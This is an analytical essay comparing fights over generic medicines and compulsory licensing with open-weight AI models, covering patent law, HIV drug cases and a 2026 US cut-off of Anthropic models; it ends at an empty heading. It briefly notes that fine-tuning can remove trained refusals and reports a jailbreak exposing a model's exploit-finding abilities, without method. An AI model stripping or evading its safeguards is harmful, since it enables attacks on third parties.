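# What the fights over generic medicines and compulsory licensing suggest about open-weight AI and safety

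## Patented medicines, generic copies and model weights

A generic medicine is a copy of an existing medicine, with the same active ingredient but made by a different producer. The company that developed the medicine, the originator, usually holds patents on it. From the 1970s on, poorer countries fought for ways to make or buy cheap copies in spite of those patents, and opponents warned that quality and safety would suffer. Many governments now want artificial intelligence models that they can download, run and change themselves, and they hear similar warnings. Lessons from the older dispute apply to the newer one only as far as medicines and models are alike, and in several ways they are not very alike.

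### What a patent covers and how a copy reaches patients

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to make and sell an invention for a limited time. *Tracking Global Compulsory Licensing Trends in Biopharmaceuticals*, a review from the think tank CSIS, gives the usual justification that companies invest in risky research because they can expect some years without competitors. For most of the twentieth century, each state wrote its own patent rules, according to *Public Health and access to medicine. Pharmaceutical industry's role* (2019). TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement, requires members to protect patents for at least twenty years from filing, with exceptions that poorer members later fought to use.

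In exchange for exclusivity, the inventor must describe the invention in the patent well enough for a skilled chemist to repeat it. The structure of the molecule and at least one way of making it therefore become public long before the patent ends. The patent usually leaves out process know-how, such as which solvent and temperature to use, and how to keep impurities out of half a tonne of product when the textbook method makes only a flaskful. It also usually leaves out test data, the results of the animal and human trials that the originator gave to regulators. A rival can read the patent or analyse the tablets and still lack both the know-how and the data.

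In June 2026 *The New York Times* reported that a Bangladeshi company had reverse-engineered Trikafta, Vertex's breakthrough cystic fibrosis medicine (quoted in Currier, 2026). A gap in global patent law allows the Bangladeshi company to sell its version, Triko, for a fraction of Vertex's price.

A producer can legally make a generic if the patent has expired, if the originator never obtained one in that country, or if the producer has a licence. A voluntary licence is permission that the patent holder grants by contract, usually with conditions on quality and territory. A compulsory licence is a government's permission to make or import the product without the patent holder's consent, in return for payment. Governments often used compulsory licences between 2003 and 2008, mainly for HIV drugs, according to the Boston University Global Development Policy Center (2025). They used them less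 after 2010, once the Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed body, began to obtain voluntary licences from originators and pass them on to generic producers.

A generic producer then needs a factory that can meet the same specification batch after batch, and a regulator has to approve the product. Instead of repeating the originator's trials, the producer normally shows bioequivalence, meaning that the copy delivers the active ingredient into the blood as the original does, within set limits. The regulator also relies on what it already knows about the original. Many countries' regulators are too small to assess every imported product, so buyers there rely on prequalification, the World Health Organization's assessment of a medicine and its factory. Campaigners persuaded the organization to set up prequalification in 2001, and it made generics easier for UN agencies and governments to buy, according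 to Medicines Law & Policy's *The Role of Activism in Shaping Law and Policies*.

### What model weights are

Training a large AI model means adjusting an enormous quantity of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers. The weights make the model behave as it does, and they are stored in ordinary files. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's description of a model whose weights it released in July 2026, gives the model's total as 2.8 trillion weights. Most take up four bits each, so the full set takes up roughly one and a half terabytes, which fits on a disk from a high-street shop.

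An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. They lose access if the owner stops serving it, as a cut-off of US models showed in June 2026. A few developers publish the training data and training code along with the weights. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, by aicentral, gives OLMo, from the research institute AI2, as an example. Most well-known open releases don't include both.

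An open-weight release nearly reverses the drug arrangement. A patent discloses how to make a drug but forbids others to make it. An open-weight release provides the finished model, which anyone can copy at almost no cost, but leaves out most of the information on how it was made. A country with the files can use the model indefinitely but has not learned how to train the next one. The files usually come with a licence. According to a licence survey in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), the common ones permit broad use and modification but add conditions on branding, acceptable use or the size of the deployment.

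Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. It takes far less computing than the original training, and it is the main reason governments care about having the weights. Ukraine, for instance, chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for its sovereign language model, according to an account published by the Tony Blair Institute. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them, measures known as safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, points out that fine-tuning can remove the trained refusals. Whoever runs the model can also leave the filters off.

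Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model picks up some of the old one's abilities. Anyone who can put enough questions to a closed service can do this without the weights, and it is the nearest thing in AI to analysing a rival's tablets. The law treats the two differently. A drug patent blocks reverse-engineered copies until it expires. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has complained that rivals learned from Claude through millions of queries, but Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, doubts that this is copyright infringement if nobody can hold copyright in a model's outputs. Ruwitch (2026) reported in *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft* that the White House has accused Chinese firms of using distillation to gain an edge, while an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) posted in August asked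 policymakers not to confuse a legitimate technique with misappropriation. A distilled model is also only a rough copy, with some of the original's behaviour but none of its weights, and there is no agreed test of whether it is close enough, as there is for a tablet.

Anyone who downloads a large open-weight model also needs expensive hardware to run it. The easiest way to run Kimi K3 takes eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The model "can barely fit" in one such eight-chip server, and it needs at least sixteen chips of the previous generation. An older and smaller Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, runs on eight H100 chips, which the rental company GMI Cloud offers at $2 an hour each. Running one such machine round the clock would cost about $140,000 a year, not counting staff. Much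 smaller open-weight models run on consumer hardware. Many users of the large ones buy access from a hosting company instead of running the models themselves.

### The two chains side by side

The table pairs each link in the supply of a medicine with the nearest link in the supply of an AI model. The pairings are inferences from how the two industries work.

| Link | Medicines | AI models | Match |
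|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor | The originator, which develops the medicine and usually holds the patents | The developer, which trains the model | Close, except that an open-weight developer chooses to give the product away |
| Recipe | Public patent text, secret process know-how | Public weights, mostly secret training data and methods | Loose: weights are a finished product more than a recipe |
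| Factory | The generic producer | The hosting company, or the user's own machines | Partial: a host runs the product and does not build it |
| Regulator | An authority that can refuse approval and inspect the factory | An evaluator that tests the model and publishes findings | No counterpart to the power to refuse |
| Prescriber | A doctor or pharmacist | Nobody | No counterpart in AI |
| Modifier | Nobody | Anyone who fine-tunes the weights | No counterpart in medicine |
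| Person served | The patient, who takes the benefit and most of the risk | The user, who may take the benefit and pass on the risk | Partial |
| Third party | Few people, mainly through drug resistance | Anyone whom a user attacks, deceives or makes decisions about | Weak |

A company that hosts an open-weight model resembles a factory making generic drugs in one important respect, because the same model often performs worse on one host than on another, even though identical files ought to give identical results. Moonshot investigated anomalies in how its open models performed and traced a significant share of them to misuse of the decoding settings, which control how a model picks each next word. It responded by enforcing fixed values at the interface through which programs reach the model. Subtler anomalies remained, so Moonshot compared its own service with those of other hosts. It found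 a stark difference on one benchmark and, after wider testing, concluded that such differences were widespread. The more widely weights spread across hosts, it wrote in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, "the less controllable the quality becomes". Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But Willison, a software developer with no such interest, made a similar complaint as a customer in August 2025. Hosts can compress the weights to save memory, and he found that even knowing the degree of compression was not enough to predict how a hosted model would perform.

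### Who may produce, and who checks

Drug law separates the question of who may produce a medicine from the question of who checks that it is safe, though arguments about copied medicines often confuse the two. Patent offices, courts and governments that issue licences decide who may produce it. Regulators check its safety, as does the World Health Organization for many importing countries. A compulsory licence lets a factory make a drug but gives it no right to sell a bad batch, and a prequalified factory must still be legally free to produce the drug. A government can therefore favour both generous licensing and strict inspection.

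With open weights, the same company usually decides on the same day both who may run and alter a model, through its licence, and whether the model is safe enough to release. Where no authority has to approve the release, the company must make the safety judgement before publication, because nobody can recall the files afterwards. In November 2025 a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rates it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. But Moonshot had already published the weights, on 6 November. The evaluation was useful, but it was closer to a laboratory's test of a medicine already on sale than to a regulator's review. *Beyond the Binary* found large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries, and no commonly adopted standard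 for when to release a model openly.

Compulsory licensing is also a poor fit for closed models. A patent licence lets people use an invention that is already public, but a closed model's weights are secret, so permission to copy them would be useless until the owner handed over the files. A government that wanted the model against its owner's wishes would have to order the owner to disclose the weights, which is much more drastic than issuing a compulsory licence for a pill.

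### Who has drawn the comparison before

Several writers have used medicines to think about AI, mostly taking up one of the two questions and leaving the other.

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) give the fullest treatment of the access side in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*. They examine whether countries such as India and Singapore could affect the risk of a global catastrophe from AI, using the campaign for HIV medicines as a historical case. Developing countries, led by South Africa, adopted the view that public health matters more than patents, and WTO members later reinterpreted TRIPS. Abungu and colleagues conclude that poorer countries can change global rules if enough of them adopt the same story. They then ask what would happen if those countries came to see highly capable AI as essential to their development, a somewhat uncomfortable question given their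 worry about catastrophe.

On safety, they propose that developers who fine-tune the most advanced models assess the risks and report them to a government agency. If the assessment of a comparably capable fine-tuned model shows severe risk, the developer should need approval to release it. They cite cybersecurity laws such as Kenya's as precedent for the reporting duty, not drug quality rules. They also concede that the plan needs well-resourced agencies, which most of the countries concerned have lacked.

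Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite generic medicines as a direct precedent. They want a law requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish, within one to three months, a small "analog" distilled from it and between 0.5% and 5% of its size. They estimate that an eight-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759, and expect safety methods that outside researchers develop on it to work on the original too. The experiments they rely on for transferring such methods directly from one model to another only go up to models of about eight billion parameters, far smaller than Kimi K3.

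Upadhyay and colleagues use the drug precedent loosely. The central provision of the US Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets a generic producer rely on the regulator's earlier finding that the original is safe and effective, so the producer never needs to see the trial results. Their description is nearly the opposite, that the Act makes companies disclose formulations and trial results so that others can make generics. They also design their analogs so that nobody could use one in place of the full model, whereas a generic's only purpose is to replace the original.

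Tunguz, a venture investor, says that cheap copies of a drug arrive after two decades and cheap equivalents of an AI model within weeks. His example is the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, at $0.14 per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) against $1.75 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The gap now looks a little longer than weeks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. A bigger problem with the comparison is that DeepSeek trained its own model and sells it as a competitor, which makes it more like a second company's statin than a generic version of the first company's.

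Institutions have done more work on the approval side. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, and takes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model for regulating foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. The FDA makes developers prove safety and efficacy at a series of approval gates, can inspect their data and systems at will, and collects reports of harm in a central registry. The institute wants a similar gate before a foundation model reaches the market, and a duty on hosting sites to restrict or withdraw models that turn out to be harmful. It cautions that compliance costs may favour large companies, and that the FDA judges products in narrow uses while foundation models have no fixed use. The report explicitly excludes international governance, so it does not address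 the situation central to the fights over generics, where the factory is in one country and the patients are in another.

The AI Now Institute also compares AI regulation to the FDA, but is more doubtful that the comparison fits. A drug regulator can check whether a medicine works against an agreed end point, but makers of general-purpose AI seldom claim anything as testable. Doctors, insurers and whistleblowers back up the FDA when its review falls short, but few people in AI have a comparable duty. AI Now also notes that the users of an AI system, such as employers or police forces, are often not the people it affects most, a difference reflected in the last two rows of the table.

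In *Should we try to patent the sun?*, Hung, Mackenzie and Katrak (2026) compare AI for scientific research with HIV medicines and Covid vaccines, and argue that in both medical cases the science existed but access failed. They propose access as the default with justified exceptions, since they do not want every dangerous technology shared with everyone. They do not say who would decide which exceptions are justified.

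## How countries won the right to make patented medicines

Poorer countries found four ways to get patented medicines for less. Some refused to grant patents on medicines. Others issued compulsory licences, or threatened to and accepted a discount instead. A country with no drug factories can also ask a factory abroad to make copies under a special export licence, but this has happened only once.

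### Refusing the patent

When states still wrote their own patent rules, a government that wanted cheap copies could refuse to grant patents on medicines. According to Baker's *Report on Compulsory Licensing Provisions in the National Patent Legislation* (2025), half the members of the Paris Convention, then the main patent treaty, excluded medicines, farm technologies or both from patenting in the middle of the twentieth century. Many of these countries were in Europe.

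India joined them with its Patents Act of 1970, which took effect in 1972. The Act allowed patents on the process for making a medicine but not on the medicine itself. Under a product patent, anyone else who sells the patented molecule infringes, however they made it. In India, a chemist who found a different sequence of reactions could make the same molecule and owe the patent holder nothing. Indian companies spent three decades getting good at this, and by the 1990s they were selling cheap copies across the developing world.

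In the 1960s and 1970s, the originators' home governments tried to raise patent standards through the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. Newly independent countries wanted the freedom to copy that many richer countries had used while industrialising, and the talks stalled. According to Baker, the drug companies and their governments then took the matter to the trade negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1994. This gave them leverage, because a country had to accept TRIPS to join the WTO.

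TRIPS ended India's approach. It required countries that did not grant product patents on medicines to start doing so, according to South Centre's *The Doha Declaration on TRIPS and Public Health Ten Years Later* (2013), and India complied in 2005, when its transition period ended. Process patents also became harder to work around, because under the treaty text published by the WTO, a court can order someone who sells an identical product to prove that they made it by a different process. Indian producers could keep making copies they already sold if they paid a royalty, but they could no longer copy each new drug as it appeared. Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*, warn that generic supplies of new essential medicines may disappear unless producers get licences or governments use the exceptions in TRIPS.

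The poorest countries still don't have to grant or enforce medicine patents. WTO members have exempted countries the UN classes as least developed until 2033, or until they leave that category. Dunn and colleagues found 46 occasions between 2004 and 2009 on which governments invoked this exemption, 34 of them specifically for HIV medicines. No government has publicly invoked it since, perhaps because governments don't have to tell anyone when they use it. This exemption appears to be the gap in patent law that let a Bangladeshi company copy Trikafta.

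Most of the countries that gained from India's Act never had a drug industry like India's. They bought from Indian factories, so their supply depended on a law they had no say in, and the supply narrowed when India changed that law. Countries that rely on open-weight models from a few foreign developers are in a similar position, though this is an inference from the drug record, not an argument Dunn or Baker makes. They can keep running the models they have already downloaded, much as Indian factories could keep making their older copies, but they have no right to the next model.

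### HIV drugs, South Africa and Doha

Effective combinations of HIV drugs appeared in 1996 and cost around $10,000 per patient a year. Death rates dropped quickly in the United States and Europe, but most infected people lived in countries that could not afford the drugs. In 1997 South Africa passed a law that allowed its health minister to import patented medicines from countries where the patent holder sold them for less. About forty drug companies sued the government in 1998, arguing that the law gave the minister almost unlimited power to override patents and unconstitutionally took their property. The US government sided with the companies and pressed South Africa to change the law.

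According to *Patent challenges in the procurement and supply of generic new essential medicines*, the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, asked the organization in 1999 to study how trade agreements affect health, and this gave health advocates a place in trade negotiations. Treatment activists joined the protests at the WTO's Seattle meeting that year.

Then, in February 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a triple HIV combination to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year, and to governments for $600. The brand-name companies could no longer plausibly argue that the drugs were expensive because they cost a lot to make. When the South African case came to court in March, a local patients' group, the Treatment Action Campaign, joined it on the government's side. By then the companies faced protests in several countries,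 and in April they withdrew the suit, leaving South Africa's law in place.

Li and Guo (2025), in *Compulsory licensing of pharmaceuticals during public health crisis*, report that the cost of HIV treatment fell from roughly $10,000 to $295 between 1996 and 2001. They credit price competition and public pressure, and argue from this that countries can get cheap drugs without compulsory licences. Compulsory licences did have little to do with the fall, but the competitors were mostly Indian companies that could make the drugs because India did not grant patents on them. The example therefore supports weaker patents at least as well as it supports leaving patents alone.

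The pressure on South Africa led African governments to demand that WTO members settle what TRIPS allowed. Ministers met in Doha in November 2001 and agreed, in the WTO's *Doha Declaration* (2001), that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" members from protecting public health. They confirmed that each government may choose its own grounds for compulsory licences and decide what counts as a national emergency. They also left each country free to allow imports of patented goods that the patent owner has already sold in another country, one of the points at issue in South Africa.

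The Doha declaration added little new law, since TRIPS had never listed the permitted grounds for a compulsory licence. It mattered more politically, because a health minister under pressure from the United States could now point to a text that the United States had agreed to.

### Licensing without consent

Article 31 of TRIPS sets out what a government must do when it licenses a patent without the patent holder's consent. It must consider each case on its merits, so it cannot license every HIV drug with a single decision. Whoever wants to make the medicine must first ask the patent holder for a licence on reasonable commercial terms and allow a reasonable time for an answer. A government can waive that step in an emergency, or when the product is for public non-commercial use, such as treatment in state hospitals, but must then inform the patent holder.

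The resulting licence cannot be exclusive, so the patent holder can keep selling its own version. Its scope and duration must match its purpose, and a government can end it once the reasons for it have gone. The patent holder receives "adequate remuneration", judged by the economic value of the licence, and can ask a court or another independent body to review the licence and the payment. The licensee must make the product mainly for the home market. A government need not apply the prior-request or home-market rules if the licence is a remedy for anti-competitive conduct.

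None of these conditions concerns the quality of the copy, which remains a matter for drug regulators.

Thailand issued compulsory licences for public non-commercial use. By the late 1990s it had about 930,000 people living with HIV. In November 1999 its state-owned drug maker asked for a licence to produce tablets of the HIV drug didanosine. The patent department refused, so the company could make only an unpatented powder, which had more side effects and was harder to take. Seven years later, after long campaigning by patients and charities, the health ministry issued a licence for another HIV drug, efavirenz. In January 2007 it did the same for the HIV combination lopinavir/ritonavir and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel. Four cancer drugs followed in 2008.

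The patent holders objected that Thailand had declared no emergency and had not negotiated. The government replied that licences for public use required neither, and that it had met with the companies for two years without getting a price cut. No country challenged the licences at the WTO. Thai researchers whom Baker cites estimated that the seven licences saved the government about $370 million over five years and brought the medicines to 84,158 more patients.

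After several years of bargaining over the prices of HIV drugs, Brazil issued a compulsory license for one of them, Merck's efavirenz, in May 2007. Merck was charging $1.59 a pill and offered a 30% cut, to about $1.11, but Indian copies cost around 45 cents. Brazil first imported the Indian version, and a state laboratory began supplying its own in 2009.

Companies in India, meanwhile, had come to need such licences too. The best documented case anywhere is the licence that the Indian company Natco won for sorafenib, a Bayer drug that slows advanced liver and kidney cancer. Bayer obtained its Indian patent in March 2008 and charged 280,428 rupees (about $5,280) for a month's treatment. Another Indian company, Cipla, was already selling a copy for roughly a tenth of that price, and Bayer was suing it for infringement.

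Indian law lets anyone apply for a compulsory licence three years after a patent is granted. The applicant must show that the public's reasonable requirements have not been met, that the price is not reasonably affordable, or that the patent holder is not "working" the invention in India. Any one of these grounds is enough, as an appeal tribunal confirmed in 2013 (UNCTAD, *Bayer Corporation Vs. Union of India and Others*, 2020). In that case, Natco had asked Bayer for a voluntary licence in December 2010, proposing a price below 10,000 rupees, and Bayer refused within three weeks. Natco applied for a compulsory licence in July 2011, nearly five months after the three-year wait ended, and the Controller of Patents granted it on 9 March 2012.

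Under the licence, Natco could sell a month's supply of 120 tablets for 8,800 rupees, which cut a patient's monthly cost by about 97%. It had to pay Bayer a royalty of 6% of net sales, which the appeal tribunal later raised to 7%. It also had to give the drug free to at least 600 patients, according to domain-b's *Natco granted compulsory licence for Bayer's Nexavar* (2012). At 7%, Bayer received 616 rupees, or about $12, on each pack sold at full price. Natco therefore had to sell about 455 packs for Bayer to receive as much in royalties as it took in from selling one of its own.

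Bayer then went to the High Court with the arguments that originators usually make. It said that a reasonable price has to cover research, including research on drugs that fail. It pointed to an assistance programme under which poorer patients paid for three days' tablets and received the other 27 days' free. It also asked the court to count Cipla's copies towards meeting the public's needs, although it was suing Cipla over them.

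In *Bayer Corporation vs. Union of India* (2014), the Bombay High Court rejected all of these arguments. Bayer had not produced accounts showing what it had spent on sorafenib, or how much of that the US government had refunded under its scheme for rare-disease drugs. The judges called the assistance programme charity, which Bayer could grant or withhold, and not a price open to the public. They held that the duty to supply the market fell on the patent holder, not on a company it accused of infringement. They also held that a medicine had to reach every patient who needed it, though a luxury product might satisfy the law by reaching some buyers.

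The judges' reasoning on affordability is more open to criticism. They noted that the patent office has no staff or powers to investigate costs, so it has to compare the prices the two sides propose. Since Natco offered 8,800 rupees, they concluded that this was the reasonably affordable price and Bayer's was not. By that logic, almost any credible applicant offering a deep discount would win on this ground, whatever the originator had spent.

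Few have applied for a compulsory licence, however. The Supreme Court declined to hear Bayer's appeal, but by 2020 the Controller had not granted another licence. In 2013 he rejected an application for the cancer drug dasatinib, partly because the applicant had not first asked for a voluntary licence.

### Threats, discounts and retaliation

A government can sometimes get a lower price just by preparing a compulsory licence. Dunn and colleagues identified 149 cases between 2001 and 2024 in which a government announced or issued a compulsory licence for a medicine, or someone formally asked it to. In 49 of them, no compulsory licence followed. The patent holder made an offer in 23 of those 49: a price discount in 14, a voluntary licence in eight and a donation in one. Colombia's dispute with Novartis over the leukaemia drug imatinib ended with a price limit and no compulsory licence.

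Dunn and colleagues read these offers as evidence that companies make concessions to avoid a compulsory licence. This is plausible, but their data cannot show whether the companies would have cut their prices anyway. The figures for campaigners' requests suggest that a threat is less effective when the person making it cannot carry it out. Patients' groups and other campaigners made the request in 32 cases, which produced three compulsory licences, eight discounts or donations, and no voluntary licences. Seven are still pending.

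Originators and their governments made threats too. In its annual Special 301 Report, the US Trade Representative lists countries whose protection of intellectual property it considers weak. Countries on the Priority Watch List get closer attention and an action plan, and those in a further category can face an investigation and sanctions. The United States put Thailand on the Priority Watch List in 2007 and again in 2008, citing the licences among its reasons. Abbott, which made the licensed HIV combination, withdrew its pending applications to register medicines in Thailand and refused to register new ones, so Thai patients lost access to drugs unrelated to the dispute.

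Such pressure began before TRIPS. In the 1980s the United States put 100% tariffs on some Brazilian goods to make Brazil change its patent law, a case Li and Guo also describe. During the imatinib dispute, according to Dunn and colleagues, the United States threatened to withdraw from Colombia's peace process. The industry still asks for this kind of pressure. In its submission for the 2026 report, PhRMA (2026), the US drug makers' association, complained that its members are constant targets of compulsory licensing.

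Thailand has issued no compulsory licence since 2008. Baker lists several explanations from other researchers: officials feared reprisals, companies became more willing to negotiate, and policy shifted towards voluntary licences. These are hard to separate, because companies have more reason to negotiate when they expect a compulsory licence, but less when they can punish a country for issuing one.

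Colombia later issued its first compulsory licence, for a different drug. In 2023 its health ministry declared a public interest in dolutegravir, now a standard HIV medicine, and in 2024 the government opened the patent to government-use licences. The government forecast savings of up to 90%. The patent holders, GSK and its HIV company ViiV, have appealed against the licence. Colombia had been one of the middle-income countries that voluntary licences tend to leave out. But generic producers licensed by the Medicines Patent Pool may sell in such a country once its government has issued a compulsory licence, so Colombia could buy from qualified suppliers abroad and did not need to build a factory.

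Richer countries have also become more willing to prepare for compulsory licensing at home. In May 2025 the European Union's institutions agreed on a single compulsory licence for the whole bloc in defined cross-border emergencies, and adopted it as a regulation later that year. Until then, only individual member states could issue compulsory licences. During the negotiations, Medicines Law & Policy welcomed the proposal but warned that the Parliament's changes would make it hard to use (*European Parliament’s amendments make the Regulation for EU-wide compulsory licensing difficult*, 2024). Brazil's Senate is considering a bill to allow licences in the interest of "oncological health", wording that a law-firm commentary in Chambers (2026) criticises as too vague.

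### Making medicines for export

The home-market rule in Article 31 caused trouble for countries with no drug industry. Rwanda could license the import of a patented drug. But a factory in a country where the drug was also patented could not lawfully make a batch mainly for Rwanda, because its own government could license production only if it was mainly for the home market. The Doha ministers asked for a solution by the end of 2002. WTO members agreed on a temporary waiver in August 2003 and later wrote it into TRIPS as Article 31bis, which came into force on 23 January 2017, according to Love (2025).

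Under this procedure, the importing country tells the WTO which medicine it needs and how much. Unless it is a least-developed country, it must also show that it cannot make the medicine itself. If the drug is patented there, it issues its own compulsory licence. The exporting country then licenses a factory to make only that quantity. The packaging or markings must distinguish the medicine from the ordinary product, so that traders cannot divert it to richer markets. The patent holder receives one payment, in the exporting country, based on what the medicine is worth to the importing country.

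Rwanda notified the WTO in 2007 that it wanted an HIV combination from the Canadian company Apotex, which shipped the drug in 2008 and 2009. Li and Guo give the quantity as 260,000 doses, but Rwanda's notice referred to 260,000 packs, which is much more medicine. The effort took nearly four years. It is the only completed export under the rule in the records Dunn and colleagues compiled. They found four other attempts, all involving Canada: one for imatinib, one for the flu drug oseltamivir, and two linked requests by Canadian and Bolivian parties over a Covid-19 vaccine in 2021.

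Those four failed on a requirement that Canada had added to the international rules. Canadian law allows such exports only for products on an official list, and the Canadian drug regulator must evaluate the product. TRIPS requires neither. A government may understandably not want to license exports of a medicine that nobody has examined, but the check made the speed of the response to a foreign emergency depend on Canadian administration. A government that set a similar condition for releasing open-weight models would need an evaluator that could work quickly, though this is an inference from the Canadian case, not Dunn's proposal.

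Few exports took place under the export rule, but many countries without factories had the easier option of buying copies from a country where the drug had no patent, which for older medicines was often India. The rule matters more as India grants patents on new drugs. During the Covid-19 pandemic, India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend large parts of TRIPS for products against the disease. After almost two years, members settled on a narrower decision in June 2022, which covered only vaccines and eased exports among developing countries for a limited time.

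### What counts as success

Dunn and colleagues conclude from their records that these legal tools still work and that governments should use them freely. CSIS concludes that compulsory licensing rarely expands access to medicines. The two disagree partly because they count different things.

Dunn and colleagues count 199 "instances", each of which is a government's announcement, a formal request or an actual use. These include the 149 compulsory-licence cases and the 46 uses of the exemption for the poorest countries. An instance counts as "executed" if, for example, the government issues the licence, even if nobody then buys the medicine under it. The table gives the compulsory-licence cases by type of country.

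| Countries | Cases | Licence executed | Not executed | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 43 | 18 | 23 | 2 |
| Developing | 94 | 61 | 26 | 7 |
| Least-developed | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside full WTO membership | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 149 | 91 | 49 | 9 |

Their most quoted finding is that rich countries account for 54% of the cases since 2015, up from 15% in the decade before. Those cases include requests that governments ignored or turned down, but a Medicines Law & Policy press release, *Legal tools that lower medicines prices have expanded access to medicines*, misreported the finding as rich countries issuing over half of the last decade's compulsory licences. Over the whole period, rich countries issued 18 of the 91 licences, or about a fifth. Medicines Law & Policy, where several of the researchers work, campaigns for wider use of these tools.

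The records also partly support the sceptics. Governments carried out about 70% of the cases that began between 2001 and 2016 but only a third of those that began between 2017 and 2024, although a quarter of the later cases are still open. People ask for compulsory licences about as often as they did in 2010, but governments grant fewer of them.

CSIS applies a stricter test, judging a licence by whether it led to local production, shared know-how and lasting supply. By that standard, Brazil's threats to issue licences in the early 2000s failed because they brought short-term price cuts but no new factories. Thailand's licences also failed, mainly causing uncertainty and drawing the attention of trading partners. CSIS also argues that a patent licence is of little use to a country that cannot make the product, and gives the flu drug Tamiflu and Covid-19 vaccines as examples.

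CSIS leaves out the estimated savings and extra patients in Thailand, which are the best evidence that any compulsory licence did what its government wanted. Thailand imported copies before it made its own. Those imports were a success if the purpose was to treat people, but at most a first step if it was to build an industry. Brazil's 2007 licence also led to local production, though only after two years of imports. Neither CSIS nor Dunn discusses AI, but a government that has a model's weights and cannot train the next model faces the same question of whether it wants to use the technology or be able to make it.

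Prices offer a more direct test. Baker cites a study of 24 cases in which compulsory licences cut prices by 66% to 74% on average. Li and Guo cite another in which HIV drugs bought under compulsory licences cost more than the average international purchase price in 63% of cases. Both findings can be true because the first study compares the licensed price with what the country paid before, and the second compares it with what other buyers paid. A country may get a large discount from the originator's price and still pay more than the big international programmes, which buy in bulk and often for countries with no patent in force. Where a patent blocked imports, a country could not get the international price without a licence. Correa (2018), in *Flexibilities provided by the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights*, put the cost of treatment with the hepatitis C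 drug sofosbuvir at up to $84,000 where a patent applied and expected it to be below $300 where none did.

CSIS recommends voluntary licences instead, because the originator usually supplies know-how and quality control along with the patent rights. It cites a 2019 analysis that found countries covered by voluntary licences for hepatitis C drugs treated significantly more patients than comparable countries without them. That is good evidence for voluntary licences, but it does not show that countries could do without compulsory ones. Eight of the voluntary licences in Dunn's records followed a move towards a compulsory licence. The originator also chooses which countries a voluntary licence covers. The dolutegravir licences left out Colombia, which had to choose between paying the originator's price and overriding the patent.

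## What countries now ask for in AI, and why

Colombia could not buy licensed copies of dolutegravir because the patent holders had excluded the country from their licences. In June 2026, people outside the United States similarly lost access to two of the most capable AI models, but in this case the US government decided whom to exclude.

Many governments already wanted sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can run and govern without a foreign supplier's continuing consent. Some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 such projects, according to Kerry (2026), *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*. The projects differ widely. A country that wants to keep using a foreign service needs a reliable promise from the supplier, while one that wants to train its own model needs chips, electricity and engineers.

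### The June 2026 cut-off

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models: Fable 5, sold to the general public, and Mythos 5, developed to find flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order included foreign nationals living in the United States and those on the company's own staff. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

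The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. After reviewing a demonstration, it argued that the technique had found only a few minor, already known security flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that made the problem sound more serious. According to those reports, another US company had warned senior officials that researchers could reach the model's unrestricted abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between these accounts.

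For foreign users, the legal argument matters more than the jailbreak. When a customer sends Fable 5 a question, the answer crosses the border but the model stays on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and the industry relied on that. The June letter treated remote use as an export. Mayer Brown, a law firm, calls this novel and notes that Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

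On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

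The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. But it gave every foreign customer a concrete example of a risk that had been fairly abstract until then.

### What other governments asked for

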